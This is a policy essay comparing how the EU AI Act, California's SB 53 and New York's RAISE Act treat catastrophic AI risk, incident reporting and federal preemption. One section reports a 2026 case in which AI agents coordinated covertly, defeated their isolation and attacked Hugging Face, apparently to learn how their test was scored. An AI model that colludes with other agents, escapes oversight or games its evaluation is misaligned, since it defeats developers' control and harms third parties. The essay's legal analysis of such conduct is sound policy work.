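The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

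This definition excludes few kinds of harm and mainly limits which models the rules cover. A model qualifies if evaluations show it has these advanced capabilities or if the Commission decides that it does (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Caputo expects the presumption to matter more than its wording suggests, because the AI Office has limited staff and needs a clear cut-off. A fixed cut-off could miss models that become more capable by other means, such as spending longer reasoning about each answer. The Commission can still designate such a model itself, but only if it notices the model.

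Companies whose models qualify must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't give a regulator that power.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the RAISE Act use nearly identical definitions, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Both count computing used for the original training and later fine-tuning, which partly answers Caputo's objection, but not for running the finished model.

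A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
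- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

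California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives a company 72 hours after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Both states require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Large companies write some of the criteria themselves. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if the company doesn't follow it. A company that promises less in its framework therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

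Neither state lets a regulator add a harm to the definition of catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but its review covers which models and companies the law should regulate, not which harms. New York's new AI office can recommend any amendment in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. The office can also add reporting requirements that serve the Act's purpose. Those requirements might give it more information about catastrophic risks, but probably not about unrelated harms.

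New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a rewrite that followed California's law and dropped the ban. Technology companies had opposed the bill, so the rewrite is better evidence of industry influence than anything known about California's robotaxi criteria. But the governor also had an independent reason to match California, since companies could then follow one set of definitions.

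### Agents break into another company's platform

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

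SB 53 was in force at the time, but the RAISE Act was not. Nothing suggests that the break-in injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply under either law. The agents escaped controls, and both laws name a cyberattack without human oversight as a route to catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that secret communication is not necessarily deception, or that a hacking test is designed to provoke this kind of behaviour. The second argument is weaker, because a test of hacking skill is not meant to make agents defeat their own isolation.

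The incident is therefore arguably reportable in California. Oddly, this depends on whether the agents deceived anyone, even though they had already attacked another company. If they had openly entered an unsecured system and done the same damage, SB 53 might not have required a report.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include serious harm to property and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Exposing personal data might count as such a breach. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If the agents ran on unreleased models, OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applied because it had meant to keep the test isolated. If the models were already on the market, the break-in fits the definition of systemic risk fairly well, as a threat to public security.

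California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Emotional reliance on a chatbot

A lonely user might spend hours a day with a chatbot, withdraw from friends and become seriously depressed. This harm does not count under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the chatbot has not helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime or escaped control. Even a suicide would probably not be reportable, since the chatbot was working more or less as its developer intended.

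The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to a person's health, even if the AI system caused them only indirectly. An ordinary text chatbot is not on the high-risk list, and the Commission could not add it under Article 7 because companionship is not one of the list's eight areas. But a developer whose model has systemic risk must also report serious incidents, so a death linked to a chatbot built on such a model could count as one.

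The Act also prohibits companies from using purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, or from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". A chatbot designed to make children feel guilty for logging off might well break this rule. The rule is harder to apply when an adult becomes dependent on a chatbot that is merely friendly and always available.

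Other state laws cover some of this gap. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and has let injured users sue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain savings clauses that leave duties under other laws in place.

### Many small errors

Suppose people ask one model a billion questions a day and one answer in 10,000 costs the user $30. The losses come to $3 million a day and pass $1 billion in about eleven months. SB 53 and the RAISE Act still would not cover these losses, because they don't come from a single incident and honest mistakes are not among the three kinds of conduct.

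Few of these errors would be serious incidents in the EU either, unless the model was making decisions about, say, job applicants and the errors amounted to unlawful discrimination. The definition of systemic risk is more promising because it covers a model's reach and the spread of harm through other products. But the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, and weaker models also make mistakes.

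Levy and Perl propose a more direct approach, in which an authority would set an acceptable failure probability and define the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then vary sample inputs at random and calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without access to its inner workings. They demonstrate this on an automated braking system. The method relies on a statistical assumption that does not always hold, and it does not measure deliberate attacks, so it would have been little help with the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator would also need to consider volume, because a failure rate of one in a million still produces 1,000 errors a day in a system that answers a billion questions daily.

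| Failure | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's platform | Arguably reportable, as deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Probably a systemic risk if the models were on the market, but possibly excluded as testing if they were not |
| A user is harmed by emotional reliance on a chatbot | Does not count, probably even if the user dies | Death or serious illness may be reportable if the underlying model has systemic risk, and some manipulation is illegal |
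| One model makes many small errors | Does not count, whatever the total loss | Counts mainly if errors infringe rights or come from advanced capabilities |

### Washington's attempt to displace state laws

As with vehicle rules, the federal government may displace these state laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

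An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force has no federal AI statute to rely on, so it has to find another legal basis. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law the following month.

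The FCC had apparently not adopted a disclosure standard by early December 2026. If it adopts one, states will have a strong case that it lacks the authority to do so. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is not obviously a form of either. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine would make the agency's case harder.

Congress could preempt the states much more securely. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 15. Congress had apparently still not passed one by early December, though members have introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

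A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

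That draft may preempt state laws on harms that its federal duty does not cover. If a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage emotional dependence, a company could argue that the law targeted development and was therefore preempted. But emotional dependence is not a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, so if Congress adopted a similar definition, the federal duty would not cover it. A savings clause for state laws on non-catastrophic harms would close this gap.

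*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators on a draft Senate bill want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover all three failures because it does not depend on a fixed list of harms. But if the federal agency interpreted it narrowly, the states could not fill the gap.

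California's SB 53 similarly preempts local rules adopted since January 1, 2025, that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### A power to block training

All three laws focus mainly on models that companies have released or are using. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants government to intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

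The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which supports the case for earlier intervention. A permit required only for public release might have come too late, but evaluators inside the company could have noticed that the agents were communicating.

"Risky" is hard to define. If Congress borrowed SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, officials would have to show that a model that did not exist yet posed a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, which they might rarely be able to do. If Congress said only "unsafe", officials could block almost any large training run, and companies could not reliably know in advance whether their plans were acceptable.

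David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Stigler's theory gives him some support. Stigler expected established companies to seek government control over new rivals, and a power to stop training is about the strongest control possible. Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators would also cost a small developer proportionally more than they cost Anthropic. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and leading companies that slow down together don't lose ground to one another.

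But the charge does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because Congress has not adopted the plan and policy has not shifted in anyone's favour. The proposed wait would also delay whichever companies had the strongest models, probably including Anthropic, and smaller competitors could use the time to catch up. Whether the plan protected established companies would depend on its details, especially whether it exempted smaller developers and let newcomers appeal against a refusal. Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to examine those details closely, but it doesn't show that the risks are unreal.

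### Precise lists and open-ended clauses

With a precise list, companies know what they must do, and officials find it harder to punish a firm they dislike. An executive can read SB 53 and know that a chatbot's bad tax advice is not a critical safety incident. But the list clearly excludes two of the three failures above, and adding them would require a new law. Caputo warns that "overspecification can prove a trap" when technology changes, although he accepts that rules need some specificity to mean anything.

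An open-ended clause can cover a harm that nobody foresaw, but it can also cover considerations that should not count. Under Article 82's "other aspects of public interest protection", an authority might order changes to a hiring system because the system puts recruiters out of work. Commission review and the requirement to consult another public body first reduce that risk. Without such checks, the clause would give local officials the kind of discretion that cities once used against jitneys.

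The choice between a list of specific harms and a broader clause should depend on what the official can do with the finding. Blocking a training run could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so the law should name the harms that justify it, require evidence, and give the company a quick appeal. Ordering a company to correct a fault or hand over data costs far less, so a broader clause is easier to defend for those orders.

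Congress could combine the two by letting the agency block training only to prevent catastrophic harms on a short list, while requiring companies to report any serious or widespread harm, listed or not. The agency could not stop a training run on the grounds that users were becoming dependent on a chatbot, but it would have the evidence to ask Congress for a rule. It might also be allowed to add a harm to the list for perhaps two years, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress confirmed it.
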